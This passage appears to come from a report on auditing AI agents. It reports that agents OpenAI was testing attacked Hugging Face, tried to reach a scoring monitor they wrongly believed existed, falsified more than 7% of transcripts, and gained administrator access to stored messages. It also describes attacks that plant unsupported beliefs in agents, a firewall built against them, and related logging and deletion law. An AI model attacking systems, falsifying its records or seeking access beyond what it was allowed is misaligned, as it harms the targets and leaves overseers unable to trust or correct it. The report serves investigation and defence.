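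Li and colleagues have the program trace each report to its original source, which they call its provenance root, and treat reports with the same root as dependent. They note that someone can create false agreement on purpose. For instance, a seller's agents might bid against each other in an online auction so that a buyer takes the apparent demand as evidence of the item's value. If the links to the original source are missing or contradictory, the program marks the source as unknown and requests verification before making an important change.

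The program also keeps a history of changes to each belief, which can reveal a series of small steps that together go beyond the evidence. Li and colleagues tested both checks in four-round interactions with GPT-4o mini, an older and relatively weak model. The tests included 240 cases in which an attacker tried to plant an unsupported belief and 219 sound updates that the agent had already accepted.

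| Method | Unsupported updates accepted (of 240) | Sound updates blocked (of 219) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 74 | 0 |
| List of verified sources | 24 | 0 |
| Classifier that uses provenance | 20 | 10 |
| Firewall without the two checks | 74 | 0 |
| Full firewall | 0 | 0 |

The researchers matched the attacks and the sound updates on the number of apparent sources, the support from evidence and the declared reliability, which is why the firewall achieved nothing without the two checks. They removed both checks together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. They also built the attacks around the weaknesses that the checks address, and left forged provenance and corrupted registries for later tests.

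In a test with 1,013 deceptive requests that included images, the firewall reduced unsafe responses from 67.9% to 8.2% and blocked 2.5% of harmless cases. Another test, with 400 attacks through tools and memory, provides weaker evidence because both the firewall and a simple list of trusted tools stopped every attack.

Other results in the paper come from simulations of processes the researchers assumed, and detecting polarisation early across large groups of agents is still a proposal. The tests all measured how well a program blocked bad updates, and none had a person reconstruct what had happened from the records.

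### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reviewed the records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and describe what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI and had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, as well as about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

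The records let the reviewers identify a false belief and its source. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills and had read the paper that describes the test. They concluded from the paper that a scoring program would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers. As far as the reviewers could tell, OpenAI had not used such a check.

The reviewers could say less about each agent's motives. They had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and it classified 97 as wanting information about the scoring program or access to it. The reviewers didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. An agent's written reasons may also differ from its actual ones, and the reviewers couldn't test this by removing a reason and running the agent again. OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of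 the agents, so nobody could query it.

The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. The reviewers estimated the times of individual actions and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. The order of actions is clear within one transcript, but the estimates matter when someone compares several agents' actions.

To check how complete the transcripts were, the reviewers picked 100 random messages from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. But most transcripts had small gaps, so the collection covered only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other auditors can use this method whenever two separate records cover the same events.

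More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. The cases the reviewers found were small experiments and easy to recognise, but a successful falsification might leave no sign. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to the system that stored the messages, which OpenAI copied on 20 July. The reviewers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but couldn't rule it out. If OpenAI had regularly sent hashes of the messages to a system the agents couldn't reach, the reviewers could have checked for later changes. Hashes would not have exposed the falsified transcript entries, because those were already false when the system recorded them.

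Many transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. It overlooked a large amount of data while preparing one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

OpenAI's selection of records also mattered. It first supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the attack. It later added a larger set of agents that had used the main message board, and the reviewers substantially revised their report. OpenAI also set the dates under review and could remove non-public information from the published version. Wijk and colleagues state that these removals left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

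According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants outside investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. The August review didn't cover either question. To answer them, investigators would need records of how OpenAI trained the model as well as what the agents did.

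### What the AI Act requires companies to log

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require companies that provide or use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

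Under the EU's new timetable, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

The purchasing assistant would probably not count as high-risk. Even if it did, the company could delete the logs after six months, which is when the investigator arrived. The Act doesn't specifically require logs to include justifications or withdrawn beliefs. It lists the required contents in detail only for certain systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces. Those systems' logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

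### Keeping records and deleting them

A complete record helps the investigator, but it may contain personal data that someone wants removed. Under the GDPR, a company may keep data that identify a person only as long as it needs them for its purpose. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, with exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. The company could probably keep the inspector's name while the insurance claim is open. Keeping every employee's conversations with the assistant forever in case of a future fire would be much harder to justify.

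Deleting an entry from a hash-linked log breaks the chain. A designer can avoid this by storing the personal text in a separate file and putting only its hash in the log. The company can then delete the file without affecting the chain. If the text is short, though, someone could recover it from the hash by guessing. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, and a computer can hash them all almost instantly. The program should therefore add a long random string to the text before hashing it, and the company should delete that string along with the text. The investigator will still see that an entry existed and when, but not what was in it.

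Recorded reasons can make deletion more thorough, because a forward query can find other beliefs that would still reveal the deleted fact. The company can then decide which of them it must also delete.

Some fields are risky to collect at all. Li and colleagues warn that inferring how easily a person's beliefs can change threatens mental privacy, because anyone who wanted to manipulate that person could use the information. In their later experiments, they score the pressure in a message instead. They suggest keeping these scores only briefly, limiting who can see them and letting users contest them. But if the company deleted the scores after 30 days, the investigator couldn't find out in September why the firewall had rejected a warning in March.
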